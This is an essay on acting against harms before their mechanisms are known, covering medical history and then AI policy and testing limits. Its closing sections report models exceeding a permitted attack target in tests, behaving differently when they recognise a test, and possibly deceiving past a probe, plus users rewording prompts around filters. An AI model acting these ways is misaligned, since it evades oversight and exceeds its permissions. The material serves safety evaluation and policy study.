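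Some biological evidence was available. In 1953 Ernst Wynder and colleagues produced tumours on mice by painting tobacco tar on their skin. The US Surgeon General's report of 1964 drew on both animal experiments and studies of smokers when it concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer in men. Congress soon required warnings on cigarette packs. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and fewer than 12% did in 2022. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so the age-adjusted death rate from the disease among American men kept rising until about 1990. It has since fallen by more than half.

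### Why parents laid babies on their fronts

Sudden infant death syndrome, or SIDS, is the death of a baby that doctors cannot explain even after an autopsy and an investigation of the scene. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005), in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, traced how advice on preventing it changed. Around 1900, people blamed such deaths on mothers, especially drunk ones, lying on their babies. By the 1940s pathologists had realised that this explained few of the deaths. In 1944 Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that two-thirds of the babies who had supposedly suffocated were lying face down, although most babies at the time slept in other positions. A health campaign then told parents not to put babies to sleep on their fronts.

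The campaign was brief. In 1945 a paediatrician named Woolley covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and measured the oxygen in the air they breathed. The oxygen level fell only when he used a rubber sheet, and the babies moved if something obstructed their breathing. He rejected the idea that babies suffocated on their fronts, and complained that it made parents blame themselves. Other doctors proposed infection, inhaled vomit or a reaction to milk. Woolley's experiment was sensible, but it tested only one way in which sleeping face down might kill a baby, and it left Abramson's observation unexplained.

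Childcare books then began to recommend the front position. Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care*, the best known of them, switched from recommending the back in its 1955 edition to recommending the front in 1956. Spock argued in 1958 that a baby on its back was more likely to choke if it vomited, and might develop a flat patch on its head. Other authors claimed that the front position reduced wind, eased breathing or prevented coughing. Gilbert and colleagues examined 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain between 1940 and 2002, and found that a substantial share of those from 1954 to 1988 favoured the front. A few authors objected, including one who in 1966 called the front position an American fashion and thought the danger of suffocation too great to justify it.

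Spock was right that sleeping on the back can flatten babies' heads. *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland* reports that flattened heads became more common there as back sleeping spread. But Gilbert and colleagues found no clear evidence that babies on their backs inhale more vomit. Babies do sleep longer on their fronts, but probably because the position makes them harder to rouse and weakens their control of breathing and circulation, so the longer sleep that parents noticed may have been part of the danger.

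Nobody ran a randomised trial. What researchers had instead were case-control studies, which compare people who suffered a harm with similar people who did not. These give an odds ratio:

(deaths on the front / deaths on the back) ÷ (living babies on the front / living babies on the back)

Gilbert and colleagues pooled the first two studies of sleeping position and SIDS, from London and Northern Ireland, and got an odds ratio of 2.93. Because SIDS is rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so this result suggests that front sleeping roughly tripled the risk. The second study came out in 1970, but most parents heard about the danger only around 1990, and Britain began its national "Back to Sleep" campaign in November 1991. As parents stopped putting babies to sleep on their fronts, SIDS fell by 50% to 70% in many countries.

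The remedy has not ended these deaths. *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports that they fell sharply in the United States in the late 1990s and have fallen more slowly since. About 3,500 babies a year still die in their sleep there, including those who suffocate accidentally.

### Aspirin and Reye's syndrome

Reye's syndrome damages the brain and liver, usually in children who have just had flu or chickenpox. It killed nearly a third of the American children reported to have it between 1981 and 1997. *Reye Syndrome*, a 1980 CDC report, described a study in Ohio in which researchers asked parents which medicines their children had taken. Of 98 children with the syndrome, 95 had taken aspirin or a related drug during the earlier illness, compared with 114 of 160 children from the same classrooms or neighbourhoods who had recovered from a similar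 illness. After allowing for fever and other symptoms, the researchers estimated that these drugs raised the risk about elevenfold, with a plausible range of 3 to 48 times.

Better recall among the parents of dangerously ill children probably does not explain why they reported more aspirin use. It should also have raised their reports of acetaminophen (paracetamol), the main alternative, but they reported giving it only half as often as the other parents did. To check whether the sicker children had simply needed more aspirin, the Ohio researchers looked at when symptoms began. They found that all 95 had taken the drug before the vomiting that marks the start of the syndrome.

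The CDC advised parents in 1980 to be cautious with aspirin, and the Surgeon General advised against it for children with flu or chickenpox in 1982. Warning labels became compulsory in 1986. Reported cases of Reye's syndrome fell from 555 in 1980 to an average of just under 100 a year in 1985 and 1986, and to no more than 2 a year from 1994 to 1997 (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999, *Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 through 1997*).

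Reduced aspirin use may not explain the whole fall in cases. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for doctors, lists other possible reasons, including less influenza and better tests for inherited disorders that doctors had mistaken for Reye's. But Belay and colleagues note that cases also fell in the British Isles after a warning there in June 1986, which changes in American flu seasons or diagnosis would not explain.

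Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn (1992), in *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings About the Association Between Aspirin Use*, compared yearly cases of Reye's syndrome with the number of articles about aspirin and the syndrome. The early official cautions had no clear effect. The steep fall in cases coincided with heavy news coverage in 1982, and much of the fall came before warning labels appeared on aspirin. Parents could easily switch to acetaminophen, which was just as cheap and stood on the same shelf.

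### How much people knew when they acted

| Harm | What people believed when they acted | What researchers learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Cholera | Patients swallow something that multiplies in the gut | Robert Koch identified the bacterium in 1883, and Sambhu Nath De demonstrated its toxin in 1959 |
| Childbed fever | Doctors' hands carry decaying matter | Louis Pasteur found streptococcus bacteria in patients in 1879 |
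| Lung cancer | Something in tobacco smoke causes tumours | In 1996 Mikhail Denissenko and colleagues matched damage from a chemical in smoke to mutations in lung tumours |
| SIDS | No agreed theory | Still unexplained, though front sleeping probably makes babies harder to rouse |
| Reye's syndrome | Aspirin during a viral illness somehow brings it on | Exact cause still unknown |

"Before the mechanism was known" can therefore mean several things. Snow did not know about the bacterium, but he had a theory of how cholera reached people, and without it he would have had little reason to go door to door asking about water. Semmelweis's theory led him to a remedy, but an incomplete one. OpenAI was in much the same position as Snow when it dealt with the goblins, because it had traced the cause in training but not the computation inside the model.

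Reye's syndrome is the better precedent for acting with almost no theory. *Potentially Hazardous Drugs in the Paediatric ICU*, a review published in 2026, still describes its exact cause as unknown, more than thirty years after the disease nearly vanished from the United States. *Studying the Evolving Knowledge of Adverse Drug Reactions* draws the general lesson that regulators can reduce a drug's risks even when nobody can explain the reaction. In this case, regulators knew which drug to remove, had a substitute for it, and could count cases because the disease was distinctive.

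### What waiting cost

Gilbert and colleagues estimated how many deaths resulted from advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts. They assumed that without it, the SIDS rate in England and Wales would have been 0.6 deaths per 1,000 births, the level it reached after the 1991 campaign. On that basis, about 11,000 extra babies died there between 1974 and 1991. They estimated at least 50,000 such deaths in the United States, Australasia and the rest of Europe. They call the estimate for England and Wales crude, and it attributes the whole difference in death rates to sleeping position.

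Whether the evidence was adequate in 1970 is debatable. The confidence interval for the pooled odds ratio ran from 1.15 to 7.47, so the true effect could have been small. When Gilbert and colleagues compared the front with all other positions, instead of only the back, the result did not become statistically significant until 1986. The Northern Irish study treated its finding as doubtful, because it held for the position in which babies usually slept but not for the one in which parents found them. Still, the early results were a good reason to do more research quickly, but nobody published another study for sixteen years. Several researchers collected data in the 1970s and early 1980s that they did not publish until 1986 or later.

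The advice also made its harm harder to detect. Once experts recommended the front position, the families who followed them tended to have babies who were at low risk for other reasons. If front sleeping tripled the risk, but babies whose families ignored the advice had twice the risk to begin with, a study would find an odds ratio of only about 3/2, or 1.5. Gilbert and colleagues found this pattern in the real figures. The average odds ratio was 2.95 in studies published before the advice changed and 6.91 in those published afterwards.

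Some of the delay over Reye's syndrome was deliberate. The Los Angeles Times' *Aspirin-Reye's Chronology* (1987) reports that representatives of Schering-Plough, which made aspirin for children, visited the American Academy of Pediatrics in January 1982, three hours before its newsletter went to press. According to the academy's director, they threatened a lawsuit over an item about Reye's, and he held the item until the next month. In June the US health secretary said the evidence justified warning labels. The aspirin industry lobbied the White House budget office, where an official, James Tozzi, told the Food and Drug Administration that it had not made its case. The secretary dropped the proposal in November.

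Others besides industry wanted to wait. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness (2016), which defends Tozzi's conduct, notes that the academy asked for a delay ten days before the secretary withdrew the proposal, and that Tozzi's office had the proposal for less than two months. Many doctors had prescribed aspirin for decades and found the link hard to believe.

The government agreed to run a better study before deciding. A pilot in 1984 found an odds ratio of about 16, and the officials who had waited for it then moved towards labels. The main study was supposed to include at least 100 cases, but 70 hospitals found only 33 in 17 months, because the disease was disappearing as parents gave up aspirin. In November 1986 the head of the industry's Aspirin Foundation asked the researchers to carry on until they had 200. Getting that proof would have required more children to fall ill, and the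 lead researcher thought that reaching even 100 cases would take at least six years.

Soumerai and colleagues' figures suggest that the delay in labeling aspirin led to fewer deaths than it might have, because newspapers had already warned many parents. But nearly 100 children a year still developed Reye's in 1985 and 1986. At the average death rate, about 30 of them would have died each year, and labels would have prevented some of those deaths.

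Cigarette makers had used the same approach on a larger scale. In January 1954 they ran advertisements in hundreds of American newspapers saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and promising to pay for research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965, the year after the Surgeon General's report, to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". It also quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that demanding scientific proof "is always a formula for inaction and delay".

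### Evidence thresholds for AI rules

Casper and colleagues think that AI policy risks repeating this. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. A group of academics led by Rishi Bommasani argued the same year that any "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses. Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard can be impossible to meet, because AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published an account of what had gone wrong.

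The proposal by Casper and colleagues depends on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation governs how developers work, such as by requiring them to register large models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. The researchers accept that poor understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is also a reason to introduce reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Such rules may burden some companies unnecessarily, but the researchers consider that burden negligible compared with the risks.

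The medical cases show why records of harm matter. Snow relied on the government's weekly lists of deaths and on a return to Parliament that counted the houses each water company supplied. The CDC had tracked Reye's syndrome continuously since 1976, so officials could watch it decline. British officials had no such record for SIDS, which became a registrable cause of death only in 1971. When the numbers rose, people assumed that doctors were relabelling other deaths.

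The two sides are closer than they sound. Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned. The report counts simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence, alongside harms that have already happened, and recommends policies that generate more evidence, including a system for reporting harmful incidents. Neither side asks regulators to wait until someone can explain the computation inside a model.

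The history is much weaker support for acting early on substantive rules. Suppose a restriction would prevent harm worth *B* if a warning is right and would waste *C* if it is wrong. Acting makes sense when the probability *p* that the warning is right satisfies

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If missing a real harm is twenty times as bad as a needless restriction, a 5% probability of harm is enough to justify acting. Reye's and SIDS show that *B* can be very large. For Reye's, *C* was probably small, although industry's allies warned that more children would die of overdoses of other drugs. But people remember these cases because the warnings were right, so the cases can't be used to estimate *p*. The same is true of the other precedents Casper and colleagues cite, including acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

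To estimate *p*, someone would have to list early warnings as they were made, including the false alarms, and count how many proved correct. Soumerai and colleagues note that faulty studies of everyday products often frighten the public. The list should also include the long search for a link between coffee and bladder cancer, and Spock's advice of 1956, since he too was trying to protect babies from a danger that seemed plausible, without waiting for proof.

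## Measures that failed and what was not understood

Spock's advice was one of many well-meant measures that did harm. Five others went wrong in different ways. Britain had a cure for scurvy and lost it. A dengue vaccine probably put some vaccinated children at greater risk. Mosquitoes became resistant to the insecticide that was supposed to wipe out malaria. Prison visits meant to frighten teenagers away from crime may have led more of them into it. Heart drugs that corrected irregular heartbeats killed some patients.

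### How Britain lost the cure for scurvy

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. The gums swell and bleed, old wounds reopen, and patients who go untreated die. *Scurvy*, a German history of the disease, describes a 1747 experiment in which James Lind, a Royal Navy surgeon, divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The navy began issuing lemon juice to the fleet in 1795, and scurvy became rare on its ships.

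Nobody knew which part of the lemon cured scurvy, and acid was an obvious guess. *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* reported in 1800 that crystals of citric acid had cured the disease. Trotter, a naval physician, wanted a remedy that would keep on the longest voyage. The crystals cost less than juice, and he claimed they worked as well as fresh fruit. But citric acid does nothing for scurvy, so his patients must have recovered for some other reason, perhaps because they were also eating fresh food.

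According to the BBC's *James Lind*, Lind had also attributed the power of lemons to their acidity, and this led the Admiralty to try cheaper limes from a Caribbean plantation in the 1860s. Limes are just as sour as lemons but contain about half as much vitamin C, and processing destroyed much of that. Secular Solstice's *Cycles Of Scurvy*, a popular retelling, adds that the juice stood for long periods in tanks open to the air and passed through copper tubing. By the 1870s, on this account, most British ships had no protection against scurvy. Few people noticed, because scurvy takes four to eight months of bad food to appear, and ships had become faster and sailors ate better on land.

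Arctic voyages were long enough for the difference between lemon and lime juice to show. HMS *Investigator* sailed in 1850 with lemon juice, and its crew had remarkably little scurvy for two years. The *Alert* and the *Discovery* sailed in 1875 with lime juice, and their crews were suffering severely from scurvy by the end of the first winter.

A century after Trotter prescribed acid to cure scurvy, some doctors believed that acid caused it. *Scurvy among the Troops* (1900), an editorial, summarises the view of Almroth Wright, a professor at Netley, that scurvy came from too much acid in food. Wright recommended lactate of soda to make the blood more alkaline. According to an essay on the blog Idle Words (2010), Edward Atkinson, a doctor on Robert Scott's last Antarctic expedition, favoured a version of this theory, and the expedition carried a sodium salt to try on patients.

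The navy could have avoided its mistake without knowing about vitamin C. In 1918, ten years before anyone identified the vitamin, researchers fed samples of the navy's lime juice to animals and found that it often gave no protection against scurvy. In the 1860s, the Admiralty could have compared crews on long voyages, some with lemon juice and some with lime. Not knowing the active ingredient was a good reason to go on buying lemons, but the theory about acid made limes look like a safe substitute.

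### A vaccine that helped most children

Dengue is a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. The virus has four types, and doctors had known for decades that a second infection, with a different type, is more likely to be severe than the first. Sanofi Pasteur's Dengvaxia was the first dengue vaccine to reach the market. *State of the Art on Vaccine Development Against Dengue Infection* describes the vaccine's three large trials, in which 35,146 children aged 2 to 16 received Dengvaxia or a placebo. Over the first 25 months, Dengvaxia reduced symptomless infections by about 42% in children who had already had dengue, but not at all in those who had not.

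A more serious problem appeared in the third and fourth years, when vaccinated children aged 2 to 5 had more than six times the usual risk of going to hospital with severe dengue, according to *Efficacy of Dengue Vaccines in the Prevention of Severe Dengue in Children*. Children aged 9 and over benefited on the whole, and regulators licensed the vaccine for them. *Refined efficacy estimates of the Sanofi Pasteur dengue vaccine CYD-TDV* dates the first mass campaigns, in the Philippines and Brazil, to 2016 and 2017.

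Age was partly a stand-in for earlier infection, since older children have had more time to catch dengue. *The Impact of the Newly Licensed Dengue Vaccine in Endemic Countries*, a paper first submitted in April 2016 and later updated, gave reason to doubt that a minimum age was enough. In the fourth year of the Asian trial, 12 vaccinated children aged 9 to 11 went to hospital with dengue, compared with 3 in the placebo group. If the vaccine had made no difference, about 6 vaccinated children would have been expected to go to hospital. These numbers are very small, but they suggested harm rather than protection.

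The Dengvaxia trials had taken blood before vaccination from only a minority of the children, so researchers had to work out afterwards who had already had dengue. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* gives five-year results for children aged 9 to 16. Among children who had never had dengue, vaccination raised hospitalisations for the disease by 44% and severe cases by 132%. Among those who had already had it, vaccination cut hospitalisations by 80% and severe cases by 84%.

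About 830,000 Filipino children received the vaccine, and the paper assumes that 15% of them had never had dengue. Let *h* be the five-year risk of hospitalisation for an unvaccinated child who has never had the disease. In the trials, an unvaccinated child who had already had it faced a risk of 1.72*h*. Therefore

hospitalisations prevented / hospitalisations caused = (0.85 × 1.72*h* × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.44*h*) ≈ 18

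For severe dengue the ratio is about 10. By the same arithmetic, the vaccine would cause more hospitalisations than it prevented only where more than three-quarters of children had never had dengue. But although the average was favourable, the vaccine may have put some 125,000 Filipino children at greater risk, and nobody had done the testing needed to identify them.

The size of that risk is uncertain. *Dengue Vaccine*, the 2021 recommendations of the US government's vaccine advisers, reports that vaccinated children who had never had dengue had 1.41 times the risk of hospitalisation of similar unvaccinated children. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.68, so chance could explain the difference. The likely mechanism is that the vaccine acts as a silent first infection, so the child's first real infection behaves like a second one.

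In September 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) limited its recommendation of the dengue vaccine to people aged 9 to 45 who had already had dengue. Doctors can identify these people with a blood test without knowing how a first infection makes the next one worse. Still, what doctors knew about second infections was a good reason to take blood from every child at the start of the trials. Even a rough idea of the mechanism can help researchers decide which groups to compare.

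### Mosquitoes that evolved

The people who tried to eradicate malaria knew that mosquitoes spread it, which scientists had discovered in the 1890s. They also had DDT, a powerful insecticide that killed mosquitoes resting on the walls of houses and needed spraying only once or twice a year. In 1955, WHO member countries approved a worldwide eradication campaign. *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes how the campaign's planners assumed that they already knew enough and that further research was superfluous. The planners abandoned older methods such as draining marshes, although nobody knew how to deal with malaria in tropical Africa.

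The planners did know about resistance, which had appeared in Greek mosquitoes by 1951. Supporters of the campaign used it as an argument for speed, hoping to finish before DDT stopped working. A simplified model shows why they had reason to hurry. Suppose spraying kills a share *k* of ordinary mosquitoes in each generation and none of the resistant ones. Then

(resistant / ordinary) next generation = (resistant / ordinary) now × 1 / (1 − *k*)

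If spraying kills 90% of ordinary mosquitoes in each generation and one mosquito in 10,000 is resistant at first, resistant mosquitoes make up half the population after four generations. In reality, resistance spreads more slowly, because spraying misses many mosquitoes and resistant ones breed with ordinary ones. In the model, resistance spreads faster when a spray kills more of the ordinary mosquitoes.

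More than 50 species in the mosquito group that carries malaria have shown some resistance to DDT, according to *Global Status of DDT and Its Alternatives for Use in Vector Control*. One mutation, in a gene called *kdr*, protects the mosquito's nerves against both DDT and the pyrethroids, the other main group of insecticides. Someone who knows about this mechanism can predict that replacing DDT with a pyrethroid may not help.

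Malaria, however, came back more often because control programmes weakened than because mosquitoes became resistant to insecticide. *Malaria resurgence* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 75 resurgences in 61 countries and recorded every cause that earlier writers had suggested. Those writers blamed weakened control programmes for 68 of the resurgences and insecticide resistance for 14, often naming several causes for the same one. Sri Lanka reduced its malaria cases from 2.8 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, then stopped spraying in 1964. By 1969 it had 538,000 cases.

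The evidence for many of these explanations is thin. Cohen and colleagues found in-depth analysis for only 45 of the 273 proposed causes, though weakened programmes were the most common cause among those 45 too. Resistance to DDT also made programmes harder to sustain because the replacements cost more. Resistance and a shortage of money caused Nicaragua's campaign to fail in 1960. Indonesia also had resistant mosquitoes, but it reduced malaria again by intensifying its efforts.

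Nájera and colleagues object to the idea that people can solve problems before they fully understand them, which they think is still common in malaria work. They mostly mean understanding local conditions, such as where people catch malaria, what keeps spraying teams away, and why cases are rising again. They want health workers to investigate such questions throughout a campaign. The later campaign against smallpox did this and succeeded, though smallpox is a very different disease.

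### Prison visits for teenagers

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began trying to frighten teenagers out of crime by telling visiting groups aggressive, often exaggerated stories of rape and murder. In 1979, the television documentary *Scared Straight* reported that 16 of 17 young offenders had stayed out of trouble for three months after a visit. More than 30 states copied the programme. It was cheap, with one version in Maryland costing less than a dollar per participant, and it fitted the common belief that fear of punishment deters crime.

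The documentary had no comparison group. *'Scared Straight' and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) covers nine trials, with 946 participants, that assigned young people to a visit or to nothing, almost always at random. The six trials below reported the share of each group that got into trouble again, though their definitions of trouble differed.

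| Trial | Young people assigned | Reoffended after a visit | Reoffended without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 60 | 43% | 17% |
| Illinois, 1979 | 161 | 17% | 12% |
| Virginia, 1981 | 80 | 41% | 39% |
| Texas, 1981 | 160, in four groups | 39%, with counselling | 28% |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 82 | 41% | 11% |
| California, 1983 | 108 | 81% | 67% |

Pooling seven trials gave an odds ratio for reoffending of 1.68, with a plausible range of 1.20 to 2.36. At that ratio, if 30% of young people would reoffend without a visit, about 42% would reoffend after one. The trials were small and often poorly described, and in New Jersey only 8 of the 11 referring agencies had assigned teenagers correctly. Excluding the New Jersey trial lowered the odds ratio to 1.47, which was still statistically significant.

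A later review, *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021), disputes the finding of harm. It included 13 studies, some of them not randomised, and counted young people's own reports of offending as well as official records. It found almost no effect on offending (0.02 standard deviations in the harmful direction), but attitudes towards crime improved by 0.46 standard deviations. It suggests that behaviour may follow attitudes after a delay, which most of the studies were too short to detect.

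Neither review supports using these programmes to prevent crime. Their supporters could have been misled because attitudes did not match behaviour. In California, the young people who visited the prison did better on all eight measures of attitude, yet more of them were arrested. In Illinois, participants, parents and teachers unanimously supported the visits.

Nobody knows why the visits might cause harm. One theory is that teenagers in trouble influence one another when a programme brings them together. Another is that brutal presentations backfire, but the 1967 Michigan visits were only tours and had one of the worst results. Van der Put and colleagues compared programmes with different components, such as counselling or locking participants in a cell, and found none that explained the results. Officials can stop the visits without knowing the mechanism, but they have little basis for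 designing a better version.

### Heart drugs that did what doctors wanted

The drugs for irregular heartbeat that Howick discusses had a much better theory behind them than the prison visits did. A heart attack leaves scar tissue that can disturb the heart's electrical signals, and doctors expected to save lives by suppressing the extra beats. Some safety data from the early 1980s had linked one of the drugs, flecainide, to new rhythm problems, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the beats saved lives.

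The trial tested the theory under favorable conditions. It enrolled people who had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Before randomly assigning patients, doctors checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, so the comparison included only people in whom the treatment worked as intended. The final results for flecainide and a similar drug, encainide, cover 1,498 patients followed for an average of ten months.

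| Cause of death | 755 patients on a drug | 743 patients on placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

Non-fatal problems such as fainting were equally common in both groups, so doctors would have had little warning. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989. In 1992 they also stopped a follow-up trial of a third drug because more patients were dying on it, and they still could not explain the extra deaths.

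The flaw in the theory is easier to see when the drug's effect is split into parts. In a simple model,

effect on deaths = (effect on extra beats × effect of extra beats on deaths) + effect by every other route

Doctors had measured the drugs' effect on extra heartbeats. They assumed that the extra beats caused deaths, though the beats might only have been a sign of a badly damaged heart. They also assumed that the drugs had almost no effect on deaths in other ways. CAST measured the drugs' total effect on deaths, so it did not have to estimate each of these effects separately.

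Earlier researchers had missed a similar warning. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a small trial of another such drug, lorcainide, in which 9 of 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The investigators still concluded that lorcainide was "an effective anti-arrhythmic agent", because severe irregular rhythms were less common among the patients they could still monitor at week six, a comparison that left out everyone who had died. The trial took place in 1980, but its results were not published until 1993.

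Philosophers often cite CAST as a reason to trust statistics over mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses Bennett Holman's objection that the case mainly shows the influence of drug companies' money and is not enough to rank one kind of evidence above the other. Commercial influence may explain why so many doctors accepted a weak argument, but the argument was weak regardless of who paid for it, and settling the matter required counting deaths.

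Doctors then overcorrected by applying the trial's result too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* objects that they avoided the drug in patients with many other heart conditions, although CAST had studied only high-risk patients who had survived a heart attack. CAST did not test whether the drug would harm those other patients.

### When acting without a mechanism tends to work

Set beside the five successes, these failures suggest six conditions that make it safer to act without knowing a mechanism.

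1. The harm is frequent enough to count, and someone counts it. Semmelweis could compare deaths in two clinics, but by the 1870s few British sailors were at sea long enough to get scurvy.
2. Results come back quickly. Deaths in Vienna fell within months of handwashing, but Dengvaxia's added risk peaked in the third year.
3. The measure acts upstream of the steps nobody understands. A child who never takes aspirin avoids whatever aspirin would have set off. The heart drugs intervened partway along a chain that doctors only partly understood.
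4. The target does not adapt. Sewage did not change when a water company moved its intake, but mosquitoes evolved.
5. The people treated resemble those studied, and the remedy stays the same. Limes were not lemons, and a child who has never had dengue responds differently from one who has.
6. Mistakes can be undone. Parents can turn a baby over and patients can stop taking a pill, but nobody can take back a vaccination.

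| Case | Counted | Quick | Upstream | No adaptation | Same people and remedy | Can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera, childbed fever, SIDS and Reye's syndrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Smoking | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Lime juice | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dengvaxia | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| DDT | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
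| Prison visits | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Partly |
| Heart drugs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The heart drugs met all but one of the conditions and still killed people. Because researchers could count deaths and get results quickly, CAST exposed the mistake within two years. Those advantages help only if someone runs the comparison. Prison visits were just as easy to study, yet most states adopted them because of a film.

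Each success also removed an exposure, such as dirty water, tobacco smoke or aspirin, whereas each failure added something new. Removing an exposure usually returns people to a condition that others have already lived in safely. But adding something can also work before it is understood, as general anaesthesia and many other unexplained medical treatments do.

The six conditions are a reading of ten selected cases with known endings, not a statistical finding.

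For language models, the most doubtful condition is that the target does not adapt. Users reword requests that a filter blocks, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Similarity is also doubtful, because companies replace their models every few months and release them to people unlike those in any trial. Bad replies to distressed users are common enough to count quickly, but their effects on those users take longer to appear, and a model that helps someone build a weapon may do so only once. Only some measures act upstream. Removing a faulty reward, as OpenAI did with the goblins, is like taking aspirin out of the medicine cabinet. Training a model until a probe for deception stops responding is more like suppressing extra heartbeats, because the model may go on deceiving people in a way the probe cannot detect. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within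 hours, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

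## What testing can show about rare harms

A test suite for a language model usually contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while people send the most popular models billions of queries a day. A failure that never appears in testing may therefore happen many times a day after release.

### What a clean result rules out

Surgeons face a small version of this problem when a new operation has gone well for all of its first 30 patients and they want to know how dangerous it could still be. Hanley, a Canadian statistician, published a simple answer in 1983, called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to use it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

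Suppose that each test fails with the same unknown probability *p*, and that the tests are independent. The chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits reasonably well with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The surgeon with 30 successes in a row could still have a complication rate of up to about 10%.

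If a language model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to 3 in 10,000. The highest rate in that range would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion tests without a failure. At one cent per test, that would cost $30 million for every version of the model.

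OpenAI tested whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and the later GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. That is a big improvement, but how much the zero rules out depends on the number of runs. The true rate could still be 3% after a hundred runs without a failure, or 0.3% after a thousand. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, now warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Readers don't always have the numbers to calculate how high the true rate could be. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that for one test in the card, which measures how often the model invents facts, OpenAI had not given the number of items.

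The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the grader catches every failure. If 10,000 prompts consist of 100 scenarios with 100 rewordings each, and the model treats all the rewordings alike, the developer has in effect run 100 tests and can rule out only rates above 3%. If the grader misses half of all failures, that limit doubles.

A tester usually knows something in advance, such as how often the previous model failed. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating that knowledge openly as a prior probability and updating it with the test results. It warns that methods intended to avoid prior assumptions can give different answers. For example, after 10,000 tests without a failure, one standard method gives an expected failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 and another gives about 1 in 20,000. But results from the previous model help only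 if retraining has not changed the behaviour being tested.

### The same limit in aircraft and cars

Software engineers reached this limit decades ago. Some safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* how anyone could show that a program met that requirement. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still take 340 years. The engineers faced this problem even though they could read every line of the programs. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that an international safety standard, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing but accepts that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate reliability this high.

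Self-driving cars present the problem with a less extreme target. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) compares them with human drivers in the United States, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars are at least that safe, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars more than twelve years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Other comparisons, such as showing that the cars are somewhat safer than people, can require hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

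### Forecasting from near misses

Even when a model refuses a dangerous request, a test can show how close it came to answering. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to predict failures that did not occur in testing.

1. Collect a few hundred queries of the kind that people might send, such as attempts to get instructions for making chlorine gas.
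2. Estimate the probability that each query produces a harmful reply. The direct way is to sample many replies and count the harmful ones. A cheaper way is to calculate the probability that the model gives to one particular harmful answer, which also works for probabilities far too small to show up in a sample.
3. Keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
4. Fit a curve to those ten and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

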